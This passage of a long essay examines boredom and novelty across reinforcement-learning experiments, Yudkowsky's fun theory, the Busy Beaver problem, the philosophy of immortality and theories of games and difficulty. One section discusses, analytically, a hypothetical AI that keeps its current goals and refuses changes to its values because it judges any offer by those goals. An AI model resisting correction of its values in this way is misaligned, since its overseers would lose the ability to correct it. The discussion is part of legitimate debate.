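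*Varieties of Doom* also objects to treating boredom as one more item in a utility function, like the taste of fat. It argues that the classic theory of utility cannot represent someone who misses summer in winter and winter in summer. This is too strong, because a function that scores whole histories can rate a varied year above a uniform one, as the function with a penalty of 0.05 for each repetition does. But the objection is good in practice, because boredom depends on what an agent has already done and learned, so nobody can specify it by adding "novelty" to a list of pleasant things.

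A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* proposed that boredom is a set of signals from different parts of the brain, each indicating that the current activity has not recently served that part's goals. This would explain why people with many needs keep changing what they do. However, an agent that had to eat, rest and repair itself could meet these needs with the same three activities in the same order every day. It would switch between goals without ever wanting a new way to meet any of them.

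Another objection starts from how animals search. Some appear to use a Lévy flight, a pattern of many short moves and an occasional very long one, which can be an efficient way to find scattered food without knowing where it is. The objection is that if boredom is evolution's approximation to efficient search, a smarter agent should have a better approximation and hence a better form of boredom. But an efficient search pattern only helps an agent decide where to look next. It doesn't give the agent a reason to keep looking when the likely finds are worth less than what it gives up by searching. In the worked example, all untried options look alike, so the order of search makes no difference, and the agent still stops searching.

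A better reply is that the result depends on capping every option at 1. Some tasks might have no best method, especially if they depend on mathematical problems that nobody can ever finish solving. Removing the cap is not enough, because very good options may still be too rare to be worth looking for. But suppose that one untried option in a hundred is worth more than 10, one in ten thousand is worth more than 100, and so on without limit. By the same reasoning, the agent would then explore for roughly 40 per cent of its life on average, whether it lives for 1,000 rounds or a million. How long an ideal agent explores therefore depends on how often exceptional discoveries turn up, which nobody knows for the tasks that a superintelligence might take on.

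A civilisation could explore forever without its members leading varied lives. Yudkowsky imagines an alien civilisation in which everybody plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, over and over again, while machines without consciousness search for a better one.

Novelty might also help an agent keep its options open. An agent that loops through a single experience may lose the skills and resources it needs to deal with a disaster. The *Little Alchemy* players preferred elements that could lead to many others, which suggests that people care about having options. This doesn't matter in the worked example, because every option stays available whatever the agent does. If options disappeared when neglected, the agent would have a reason to maintain them, but it could maintain them all and still choose to enjoy only one.

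The assumption that a tried option keeps its value is also unrealistic. Suppose each round has a 1 per cent chance that all the values change at once, so that a discovery lasts about 100 rounds on average. With a best option of 0.80, a trial is then worth about 2.0 over the life of the discovery and means giving up 0.30. With a best option of 0.95, it is worth about 0.12 and means giving up 0.45. After each change, a long-lived agent will search until it finds an option worth at least about 0.91, which usually takes around 11 trials, and then repeat that option until the next change. Because each change gives it a new reason to explore, the agent may never settle permanently. But if the values stayed the same for a thousand years, it would repeat the same option all that time and be no worse off by its own standard.

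### How a drive becomes an end

All these calculations assume that the agent knows how good untried options tend to be and how long it has left, but real agents usually don't. Someone who notices an odd patch of soil can't calculate the value of digging there, but curiosity might lead her to buried treasure. The If Anyone Builds It supplement answers that an intelligent machine could learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. The machine might always investigate a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, and look at discoloured soil only when doing so took little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity isn't especially well calibrated, since students who enjoy stories of Thor throwing lightning bolts are often bored by the mathematics of real lightning.

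This answer suits a machine that can reason about its own ignorance. For a simpler learner, a built-in liking for certain activities may work better than any calculation it could do. The learner would then value those activities for their own sake, even though the liking served some other purpose for evolution or a designer.

Animals seem to have likings of this kind. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to get there. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. The chance to explore keeps its appeal even when no food follows, whereas a signal that predicts food loses its appeal, so the animals probably weren't exploring just because they had learned that it leads to food. Children also begin to explore very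 soon after birth, before they could have learned much about where it leads.

Singh and colleagues asked when a designer should build in a liking for something other than the designer's own goal. They distinguish fitness, which measures how well an agent's life went by the standard of evolution or a designer, from reward, the signal that the agent learns to increase. The best reward function r* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

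r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward function r in an environment drawn at random from those it might face. F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and histories. Fitness itself is one of the possible reward functions, so the best reward function does at least as well as rewarding fitness directly. The important questions are whether the best one does better and which activities it rewards.

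To find out, they simulated an agent on a grid of 36 squares, split into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life but could be in different ones for another agent. Food appeared only in closed boxes and disappeared unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. An agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate. The agent learned by trial and error. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which depended on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

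In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. In both conditions, the best reward function favoured opening boxes and produced more meals than the best one that rewarded only eating. In the second condition, for example, a hungry agent received −0.01 while a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore "played" with the empty boxes, learned the way to them, and was ready when the food arrived.

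The agent with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while the one rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside a single box. This difference comes from the design of the environment, even though the busier agent looks more easily bored. The researchers set the chance of a box closing so that walking to the other box was usually faster than waiting. If boxes closed much faster, waiting would have been better. Some reward functions made agents keep the boxes open even more, but those agents didn't stop to eat. The experiment shows how an interest in boxes can become an end in itself, but the agent never had to get bored with them.

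### Agents that are never satisfied

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, came closer to boredom by simulating agents that get used to what they have and compare it with what they want. The reward in their study was

f = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

where r is the reward set by the task, Q is what the agent has learned to expect from the action, and ρ is a fixed level to which the agent aspires. The three weights determine how much the agent responds to the task itself, to pleasant or unpleasant surprises, and to comparison with its aspirations. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and aspiration levels, and scored the agents only on the task reward.

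The first task used a grid of 49 squares with walls and a few dangerous squares. The agent received 1 point for every step it spent on the square with food, and could stay there. Over 2,500 steps, the best agent driven only by comparison scored 2,097 on average, compared with 1,322 for the best agent that responded only to the task and 1,447 for the best that responded only to surprise. In a second version, the agent was moved to a random square each time it reached the food, so it had to keep finding its way back. The scores over 12,500 steps were 772 for comparison, 383 for the task alone and 385 for surprise.

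Comparison helped because it made every empty square count as a loss. In the first task, the agent's best aspiration level was 0.9, so a square worth 0 counted as a loss of 0.9. Squares it hadn't visited still had a value of zero, so it rated them above those it had. The agent rewarded only for the task valued all empty squares at zero, visited or not, and often went back to squares it had already visited.

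Singh and colleagues had found much the same effect. Among their agents rewarded only for eating, the most successful received a small penalty whenever they were hungry, which made untried actions look attractive by comparison. In both studies, constant slight dissatisfaction led agents to explore with little computation, because they didn't have to calculate the value of exploring. Dubey and colleagues gave their standard agents no bonus for novelty, so dissatisfaction might have had less of an advantage over agents with some other incentive to explore.

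However, the agent driven by comparison did not get bored with success. On the food square it received 1 point against an aspiration of 0.9, and this small surplus gave it every reason to stay there for the rest of its life. Like the paperclip machine, it kept searching until it found the best option and then repeated it. A higher aspiration would not have helped. When the researchers varied the level in the second task, agents that aspired too high assigned low values to everything and learned worse, while agents that aspired too low were satisfied by empty squares and might never find the food.

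Habituation, the process that sounds most like boredom, added nothing in these two tasks. The agents driven only by surprise had a few small boosts when they first found the food, then settled into a steady state. The researchers report that habituation was useful alongside comparison when rewards were rare or the environment changed, which fits the worked example, where change renewed the reason to explore. They also found that when many options were very similar, the agents stayed dissatisfied without performing any better.

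The researchers treat the agent's reward at each moment as its happiness, but admit that this is a simplification. Advanced Science News's *Always wanting more makes humans better learners* notes that the study didn't assess boredom itself. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, who wasn't involved in the research, said in Medical News Today's *Humans desire to want more may serve an important purpose* that it is surprisingly hard to set up a score that leads a robot to make good choices. Both experiments support his point, because the best reward depended on small details of the task and the learner.

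### Whether a machine would keep the drive

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine might acquire ends in this way, and write that language models may end up with instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, much as humans did. They still expect the result to differ from human curiosity or boredom, since the drives that helped a machine in training need not resemble those that helped our ancestors. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise states that even an AI that could get bored would not be bored by the same things as a human.

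They also don't think anyone could talk a machine into adopting human curiosity by describing how pleasant it is. A machine that wants only titanium cubes can predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but also that it would then make fewer cubes, and it judges the offer by the number of cubes. They compare the offer to a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. The drug wouldn't help anyone buy groceries, and some people might stand in the car park opening and closing the door.

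They also suggest that an AI that began with a drive to explore might replace it with a more efficient calculation. But by their own argument about the cubes, an AI that values exploration for its own sake can foresee that removing the drive would lead to less exploration, so its present values give it a reason to keep the drive. Replacing it makes sense only if the AI treats exploring as a means, or cares much more about something else that exploring uses up. If training made exploration an end in itself, the drive might therefore last, but the AI could spend eternity exploring arrangements of boxes that no human would find interesting.

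## Whether enjoyable novelty can run out

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer lives as a computer program. He has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000, because he has edited his mind to feel this way. Earlier he spent 67 years studying the brain, wrote more than 300 comic operas and contributed new results to group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry. Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Complex Novelty* (2008) and finds it "utterly horrifying".

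Yudkowsky objects that Peer will learn nothing from the next table leg that he didn't learn from the others, and that a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time. He also objects that Peer seems to have run out of anything better to do after only a little mathematics, some operas and the mystery of consciousness. Yudkowsky calls the set of activities that a given mind could find absorbing its "fun space", which includes only problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for that mind.

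Several readers rejected the second complaint. In the passage, Peer's "exoself", the software that manages his mind, gives him new vocations at random intervals. One reader took this to mean that the table legs just happened to follow some harder pursuits. Another explained that Peer believes he has unlimited time and computing power, and that an experience is worthless if somebody has already had exactly the same one. If Peer is right, wandering at random will eventually take him through all the fun his mind can reach.

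The readers seem to be right about the plot, but their explanation strengthens the first complaint. A slightly different grain in the wood is enough to make the next leg new by Peer's rule, even if he learns nothing from it. Whether fun space can run out also doesn't depend on what Egan meant.

### How learning uses up fun and makes more

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. A novice who works out how to solve one learns several general ideas along the way. One is that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest where they were. Another is parity, which explains why no amount of turning will ever reach some arrangements. (Yudkowsky's own childhood cube was stuck in one of these, because somebody had taken it apart and put it back together wrongly.)

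A second scrambled Rubik's Cube may still be difficult, but the solver can't learn the same ideas from it again. Larger cubes, and even a four-dimensional version, probably offer less to learn than the first one did. Each insight makes later problems easier and therefore less interesting, and a quick learner uses up the supply of insights faster than a slow one. It seems to follow that cleverer minds have less fun in total. Yudkowsky jokingly suggests solving this by making Peer so stupid that every table leg is a new and exciting challenge.

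A chimpanzee can't enjoy a Rubik's Cube. Learning makes some problems too easy but brings others within reach. For example, group theory is easier to invent for someone who has already solved the cube. Yudkowsky thinks humans have more ways to have fun than chimpanzees, and that fun space grows more than proportionally with brain size. In 2002 he wrote, without proof, that it seemed to grow exponentially with intelligence.

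The cube example makes it plausible that learning uses up problems and that some insights depend on earlier ones, but the rate of growth is a guess based on two species, and Yudkowsky doesn't count the activities of either. He may also be attributing to brains some growth that came from culture. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, point out that the knowledge available to people in the Stone Age was quite different from what is available now. If brains have changed little since then, most of the growth in human fun must have come from something other than greater intelligence.

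Yudkowsky replies that the number of enjoyable problems need only grow slowly with the size of the mind. If a mind of size N could enjoy only N² problems, he argues, it would still tire of being that size before it ran out of them. Whether it would depends on how fast it solves problems. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each mind has already solved every problem open to it at its present size. A mind that grows from 100 to 101 gains 201 new problems, and one that grows from 1,000 to 1,001 gains 2,001. If both solve one problem a day, the larger mind stays busy about ten times as long. If speed rises in proportion to size, the larger mind solves ten a day and both are busy for about 200 days. If speed rises with the square of size, the larger mind solves 100 a day and finishes in about 20 days, after which it must grow again or get bored.

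There may also be a ceiling. One reader suggested that any mind able to design a general-purpose computer can in principle understand every class of problem, so new classes might run out after a few million years, or even a few thousand. The reader later thought that minds might add new parts for new kinds of problem, much as the brain has a part for vision. Yudkowsky doubts that there is a maximum, but leaves the argument for another time.

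### The Busy Beaver argument

His best evidence that insights never run out comes from the mathematics of very simple computers. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, all starting as 0 here. At each step it reads one square, writes 0 or 1, moves one square left or right, and enters one of its n internal states, or else it halts. Its table of rules has 2n entries, one for each combination of state and symbol, and each entry can be filled in 4n + 1 ways, so there are (4n + 1)^(2n) machines with n states, or about 17 trillion when n is 5. Some halt and others run for ever. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts.

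No single program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, a programmer could find out whether any n-state machine halts by computing S(n) and running the machine for that many steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. This would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can. Each value of S(n) is still an ordinary whole number, which people can sometimes find by other means.

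To find the Busy Beaver number for n-state machines, someone has to prove that each one that runs forever will never halt. Suppose mathematicians had a finite list of reliable methods that a computer could apply, and that these eventually produced a proof for every machine that never halts. A program could then run any machine while trying the methods on it, and would eventually determine whether it halts. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so any such list must fail for some machines. It must fail for infinitely many, because otherwise adding the missing answers would complete it. Yudkowsky, more loosely, describes something like an infinite sequence of deep insights, none reducible to the ones before, and calls this suggestive but not conclusive.

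When he wrote, mathematicians had proved the first four values, 1, 6, 21 and 107, but only believed that the fifth was 47,176,870. In 2024 an online group, most of whose members have no academic post, proved it with the help of proof-checking software. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that a careful way of listing the machines cut the 17 trillion to 181,385,789. General methods settled all but 13 of these, which each needed their own proof. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it falls into a loop.

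The search is a good example of how problems that seemed impossible can turn out to be merely hard. Tibor Radó, who invented the game, wrote in 1963 that the case of four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof for four states in 1983, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five.

The proof also weakens part of Yudkowsky's case. He took the rapid growth of S to suggest that each new machine does something new and interesting. That may be true of the record-holders, but a single technique settled whether the machine halts for more than 99.87 per cent of the five-state machines that weren't loops. Machines that need a new idea are therefore very rare, at least at this size.

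The sixth value may be out of reach. Yudkowsky gave a lower limit of about 2.5 × 10^2879. By 2022 the limit had too many digits to write out even with one on every atom in the universe, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). A contributor known as mxdys raised it in June 2025 and again nine days later. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 undecided six-state machines in October 2026. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, which probably never halts. Proving this would mean solving a relative of the Collatz problem, a famous unsolved puzzle about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd.

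Larger machines are even harder to analyze. Blanchard and colleagues describe one with 748 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict themselves. If the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove the value of S(748) without adding to them. So there will always be problems that need new ideas, but Yudkowsky excludes from fun space any problems so hard that people can't learn much even from failing. The Busy Beaver argument doesn't establish how many of the endless insights anyone could reach.

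### From new facts to new enjoyment

Endless new facts are easy to find. The reader who had named himself after Peer imagined a mind that gets unlimited new experiences by contemplating the number 1 for a year, then 2, then 3, and he called the example degenerate. Yudkowsky imagines people who have used up every deep insight and have to be thrilled that 845 × 109 = 92,105. Facts about Turing machines are better because some need new ideas, but several readers still couldn't see the fun in them. One was more horrified by an eternity of useless theorems than by an eternity of artificial bliss. Another asked how the nth irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than the nth table leg.

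A third reader answered that the mathematics is only an example of the complex systems people can learn, and that people who hate school mathematics may still love the moment of insight in a video game. This defence is fair, but it assumes that people enjoy the game because they are learning, and the experimental evidence for that is weak.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy tried to state the question exactly. In slightly shortened form, their function for a mind x and a piece of information y is

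fun(x, y) = true if access(x, y) and [new(x, y) or process(x, y)]

To have fun, the mind must be able to turn the information into knowledge, and it must either be doing so for the first time or enjoy the processing for its own sake. Washing the dishes offers neither kind of fun, but a biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has the first. Euler may have had the second when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, about 2,000 years after Euclid's.

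A mind has an infinite fun space if this function is true for infinitely many pieces of information. Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit they can't prove that humans have one, and they think it almost certain that some people's fun space is finite. Their formula makes the question look easier than it is because it counts any new fact a mind can take in as fun, including the value of 845 × 109, although they say elsewhere that plenty of novelties are boring. Excluding the boring ones would require knowing which novelties a given person enjoys, which they leave to further research.

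A brain of fixed size also has a finite number of possible states, so in an endless life it must eventually grow or repeat itself. A life of a thousand or a million years only requires novelty to last that long. Nobody has estimated how long novelty would last.

### Pleasures that people can repeat

Philosophers have had much the same debate without the mathematics. Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" draws on a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who has lived for centuries and become cold and indifferent to everything. Williams thought this would eventually happen to anyone. He argued that people have a reason to go on living because some of their desires, such as to finish a book or see a child grow up, don't depend on the assumption that they will be alive. He called these categorical desires. Someone with a settled character has a limited number of them and, given enough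 time, will satisfy or tire of them all. If her character keeps changing, new desires may replace the old ones, but she may have no reason now to want that later life. The argument also assumes that she remembers enough of her past to know she is repeating it.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes two replies. One is that some desires are inexhaustible, such as a scientist's desire to discover how the universe works or anyone's desire for friendship. For knowledge, this resembles Yudkowsky's argument and relies on the same unproved assumption that there will always be more to learn. The other reply is that people might forget having satisfied a desire and so could satisfy it again.

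John Martin Fischer's 1994 reply does not depend on novelty. Some pleasures exhaust themselves, so someone who climbs a mountain just to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again. But the pleasures of food, music and sex return after a while, and Fischer sees no reason why they should stop returning in an endless life if people space them out. Williams had demanded something that would make boredom unthinkable. Fischer's answer, as Burley (2009) summarises it, is that nobody demands this of an ordinary life, so it is too much to demand of an endless one. On Fischer's account, people can keep both their characters and their memories, but he has to assume that their appetites will always recover, which has not been tested beyond a normal human lifespan.

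People also want things other than pleasure. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, distinguish wanting a warm biscuit for oneself from wanting one's child to enjoy it. They argue that an endless life need not be boring, and point out that there are several kinds of boredom. Feeling bored for a month is very different from judging correctly that nothing is left worth doing. Gorman, who defends a weaker version of Williams's view, allows that people with certain special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but thinks nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

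The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses both interest and enjoyment in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has made human work unnecessary. In passages quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, he considers the possibility that a few decades of study would use up all the interest a person could find in Shakespeare. A cup of tea offers less, but people can always make another. The 162,330th cup, on somebody's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. (The number is one more than Peer's count of table legs.)

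Bostrom suspects that interest declines even within an ordinary life. He doubts that his lectures can interest his listeners as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one, though he hopes their greater sophistication is some compensation. He doesn't think a life without further development would have to be monotonous, since it might resemble a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns by fixed rules. Yudkowsky would presumably object that someone who understands those rules has nothing more to learn from the next pattern. Both could be right, because a life of tea and kaleidoscopes might stay pleasant forever, as Fischer would expect, even after it stopped offering anything new.

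The review also describes Bostrom's suggestion that people who run out of interesting art could change their standards of interest a little each time and learn to notice finer differences. This assumes that they can change their characters in small steps and still care about the life that results. The suggestion also starts to resemble Peer's solution, since table legs differ in any number of fine details.

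### Editing out boredom

People who could alter their own minds wouldn't have to take Gorman's bet, because they could give themselves the psychological features that an endless life requires. Most directly, they could remove boredom. The philosopher David Pearce expects technology to make boredom "neurochemically impossible", and Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that a mind altered this way would enjoy washing dishes without a break. *Utopic Nightmares* proposes such an edit for a time when technology can do little else to improve people's lives. One of Yudkowsky's readers likewise saw nothing wrong with Peer, who gets ultimate satisfaction from carving table legs, except that the carving does nothing to protect anybody's life.

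The case against removing boredom is that people learn something about their situation from it. Suppose that a person's pleasure at any moment equals the latest improvement in her situation plus a constant, c. For humans c seems to be negative, because a life that never improves feels bad. Raising c would make the same life feel good without otherwise changing it. She would then have one less reason to improve her life, which would matter if it could still get better. If it couldn't, she would have nothing useful left to learn from boredom, and the objection would be much weaker.

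Whether the edit gives up anything valuable depends on what the person wanted. We can't tell from Peer's satisfaction, because the same edit could have made him equally satisfied with noughts and crosses. A better guide is what he would have chosen before the edit if he had understood its effects. Someone who mainly wanted contentment might lose very little, but someone who wanted to discover things would lose the discoveries and keep only the good feeling they used to bring.

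Yudkowsky objects to switching off a mind's sense of novelty so that it enjoys repetition, but he accepts some other edits. He would let a mind ignore the repetition in its own most basic routines. In 2002 he was also willing to move strong emotions, like those now attached to food, onto new problems, though he admitted that wanting to solve a puzzle instead of eating would still be arbitrary. He gives no separate argument here that novelty matters for its own sake.

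Forgetting is another option, and it leaves the capacity for boredom intact. One reader proposed deleting some memories and moving into a simulation of the twenty-first century, where everything would be new again to the person who forgot, although her friends might have to watch her repeat the same discoveries many times. Yudkowsky saw a problem with consent. If she suffers in the simulation without knowing that it is one, it isn't clear that her earlier consent still counts, or that she would agree to have her old memories back.

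Another reader, who enjoyed making art and telling stories more than learning, had a less drastic plan. This reader would learn at an ordinary human pace, forget some things to make room for others, and become more intelligent only after getting thoroughly bored with the challenges at their current level.

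## Why people want difficulty and want to act for themselves

Someone who plans to move up to a harder challenge whenever she gets bored must think that challenges are worth having even when she could skip them. Yudkowsky defends this view in *High Challenge* by extending a familiar prediction, in which machines do all the work and people play computer games instead. Games take effort too, so somebody writes programs that get players past the hard parts. One programmer is then adding difficulty that another removes. It would be simpler to make the game easy from the start, and the logical end of that is a screen that displays "YOU WIN" forever.

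He thinks it is a mistake to count only the win, and recommends goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach. This means judging a person's whole history and not just her final state. One reader doubted that this makes any difference, because a person's memories are part of her final state. But memories can be false. Two women on a summit could have identical memories of climbing it, even though one was flown there asleep and given her memories by a machine. Anyone who thinks that only the climber did something worthwhile is judging the women by their histories.

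Yudkowsky's case for difficulty covers only problems that can wait, which excludes many of the hardest problems in the world today. He imagines somebody who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning and making friends along the way, when an alien superintelligence offers her the cure for thirty dollars. She should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she could still have working on the problem.

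He has less to say against a life of effortless, passive enjoyment. His main reply is that he wouldn't want it, which is a good reason for him to avoid such a life but gives no reason to anyone who finds it attractive.

Keeping good difficulty while abolishing drudgery also requires telling them apart. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* is a former player's account of an online game in which people spent a lot of time travelling, buying supplies and waiting for rare items. The player thinks that removing these chores made the game worse, because each had been an occasion to deal with other people and because nobody admires magic boots that everyone gets free. The player even found the heavy penalty for dying, which could wipe out hours of progress, about right. By contrast, a reader of *High Challenge* refuses to play online games in which characters keep what they have earned, because such games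 turn into endless repetition that teaches very little skill. The *EverQuest* player may be nostalgic, having played intensively during an important phase of life. Still, the two might well disagree about whether the same evening's play was an adventure or a chore, so a designer could not tell from a list of tasks alone which ones to abolish.

### Obstacles that people choose

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of why people want a task to be harder than it has to be. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defends the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Marginalian (2026) quotes his observation that behaviour that looks irrational elsewhere in life is essential in games.

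His full definition has three parts. First, a game has a goal that you can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. He called this the prelusory goal. Second, the rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Third, the players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible. He called this the lusory attitude. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also faces an obstacle, but he isn't playing, since he would use the machine if he had one.

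The player who automated the dull parts of his online game noticed that an extraordinarily efficient method counts as an invention in the real world but as cheating in a game. This is what we should expect from Suits's definition, because a game that allowed every efficient method would soon have no obstacles left.

Suits also argued that games are the supreme good, because in a utopia that provided everything people need, playing games would be the main thing left to do. This does not follow, since the only activity left could still be less valuable than what people gave up. Anyone defending games has to explain what is good about the obstacles.

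### Whether difficulty is good in itself

Hurka and Tasioulas debate this question in *Games and the Good*. Thomas Hurka argues that good games are valuable because they are difficult, and that difficult activities are good in themselves. He points out that tying a shoelace is not normally an achievement, and that building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. The most natural explanation is that these activities differ in difficulty. Rock, paper, scissors meets Suits's definition of a game, but it is too easy to be worth much.

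Hurka's more abstract argument compares achievement with knowledge. People with knowledge have beliefs that fit the world, and people who achieve something make the world fit their aims. He thinks the match is better in both cases if it has more structure. He suggests a deliberately artificial measure of this, in which each goal a person reaches is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it.

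Suppose a woman wants to perform a new song at her brother's wedding. She has to write the song, which requires a tune and words, and learn to play it, which requires mastering the chords and the rhythm. The four smallest goals are worth 1 unit each, writing and learning the song are worth 3 each, and the performance is worth 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would be worth only 7. If she asked a machine for a finished recording, the guests would still hear a new song, but she would have reached a single goal with none beneath it, worth 1 unit. If she did all the preparation and then lost her voice, she would keep 10 units, since Hurka counts only the goals a person reaches.

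Under this method, if the seven goals formed a single chain, each a means to the next, the total would be 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 28. Filling in seven forms, each needed to obtain the next, would therefore score higher than writing and performing the song. Hurka allows that steps of the same repetitive type might add little value, which could avoid this odd result. But then much of the value would come from the variety of the steps, and difficulty would no longer be the whole explanation. Complexity also doesn't account for the value of sheer physical effort. Hurka admits that he isn't sure why people admire weightlifters more than competitive pie-eaters.

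Gwen Bradford, whose book *Achievement* appeared in 2015, bases the value of difficulty on the will. Bradford (2016), a summary of her view in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product. The product need not have any value. Standing on top of Everest has no value in itself, and someone who gets there by helicopter has achieved hardly anything. Difficulty also depends on the person, so tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with one arm. She requires competence to exclude people who succeed without understanding what they are doing. She allows luck, since otherwise the discovery of penicillin would not count.

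Bradford starts from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that it is good for people to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Philosophers usually mention reason, and she adds the will, which people exercise most when something is hard. Her account explains the weightlifter better than Hurka's does, though it seems to apply to the pie-eater as well.

One objection is that doing laundry with a tub and washboard is also difficult, yet nobody thinks people should give up their washing machines. Bradford replies that people often choose the harder way, as when they bake bread or brew beer at home though they could buy better. Hobbies are good evidence, she argues, because people choose them for their own sake. Washing machines are still a good idea because people usually have more valuable achievements to pursue than washing clothes by hand, such as raising a family.

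Bradford's evidence shows that people often choose difficult activities, but not that they choose them because they are difficult. A home baker may bake for the smell of the bread or to have something to give the neighbours. Bradford also grants that people spend much of their free time on passive pleasures. The choices in the experiment with cartoon monsters were similarly mixed. People seem to want some difficulty and to avoid much of it, so a theory that treated every added difficulty as an improvement would describe their preferences poorly.

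Skilled performers raise another problem. A violinist who has practised for thirty years may play a very hard piece with little effort, while a beginner struggles through a nursery rhyme. If difficulty means effort, the beginner achieves more. Counting the years of practice as effort helps, but a prodigy who needed little practice would still get little credit. If difficulty means complexity and skill, the violinist achieves more, but the man with one arm gets less credit for tying his shoelace. People probably admire both mastery and struggle, and the word "difficult" covers both.

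Hurka argues that if difficulty is good, then it is also good to love something for being difficult, just as it is good to be glad of another person's happiness. A professional golfer who cares only about the prize money gets the good of difficulty but not the good of loving it. Most players, even very competitive ones, get some of both. Hurka cites the baseball player Pete Rose, who was notorious for how much he would do to win. Late in a World Series game, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and he said much the same afterwards.

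John Tasioulas replies to Hurka that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* rejects both accounts as too narrow and argues that both men misunderstand play. C. Thi Nguyen thinks much of the value of games lies in aesthetic experience, and objects that difficulty is too common to explain what is special about them. Hurka (2022) calls this a puzzling reason to reject his view. He has a point, since something common can still be good. Games also offer a kind of difficulty that is rare elsewhere, with clear goals, a manageable length and few serious consequences for losing.

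These philosophers could all be partly right, because a good game can be playful, beautiful and hard. Difficulty doesn't have to be the only good in games for fun theory to hold, as long as life would be worse without it. The strongest evidence that it would be worse is how little most people would value a medal they got by pressing a button.

### Flow and the link between playing well and winning

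Difficulty can also feel good, as it does in flow, the state of being fully absorbed in an activity. Psychologists usually measure flow by asking people, during the activity or soon afterwards, how absorbed they were. The *EverQuest* player remembers it from playing in groups of six. While the group handled a hundred changing details with nobody really in charge, the player would lose the sense of being a separate person.

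A common explanation is that people get absorbed when a challenge matches their skill. Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman proposed a more exact account in 2022, in which flow depends on the mutual information between means and ends. Roughly, this is how much you can learn about whether a person will succeed from what she does. In symbols,

I(M; E) = H(E) − H(E | M)

Here M is how she plays and E is whether she wins. H(E) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the result before anyone knows how she plays, and H(E | M) is the average uncertainty left once they know. If her chance of winning is p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

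Suppose a woman plays well in half of her games, winning 90 per cent of the time when she plays well and 10 per cent when she plays badly. She wins half of her games overall, so the uncertainty about the result beforehand is 1 bit. Once we know how she played, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so knowing this reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits. The table compares this with other invented games, again for someone who plays well half the time.

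| Game | Chance of winning after good play | Chance of winning after bad play | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Too easy | 99% | 90% | 0.03 |
| Too hard | 10% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Pure lottery | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Certain win | 100% | 100% | 0 |

She nearly always wins the easy game and nearly always loses the hard one, so how she plays makes little difference and both games get the same low score. This gives a precise reason why a good challenge lies somewhere between the two. Yudkowsky's "YOU WIN" screen scores 0, like the lottery.

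The formula also suggests why a game can become less interesting to someone as she gets better at it. If she learns to play well in 90 per cent of her games, the figure for the even contest drops to 0.21. If she always plays well, it drops to 0, even though she still loses one game in ten. She then needs a stronger opponent, much as a learner who can't make any more progress needs a new activity.

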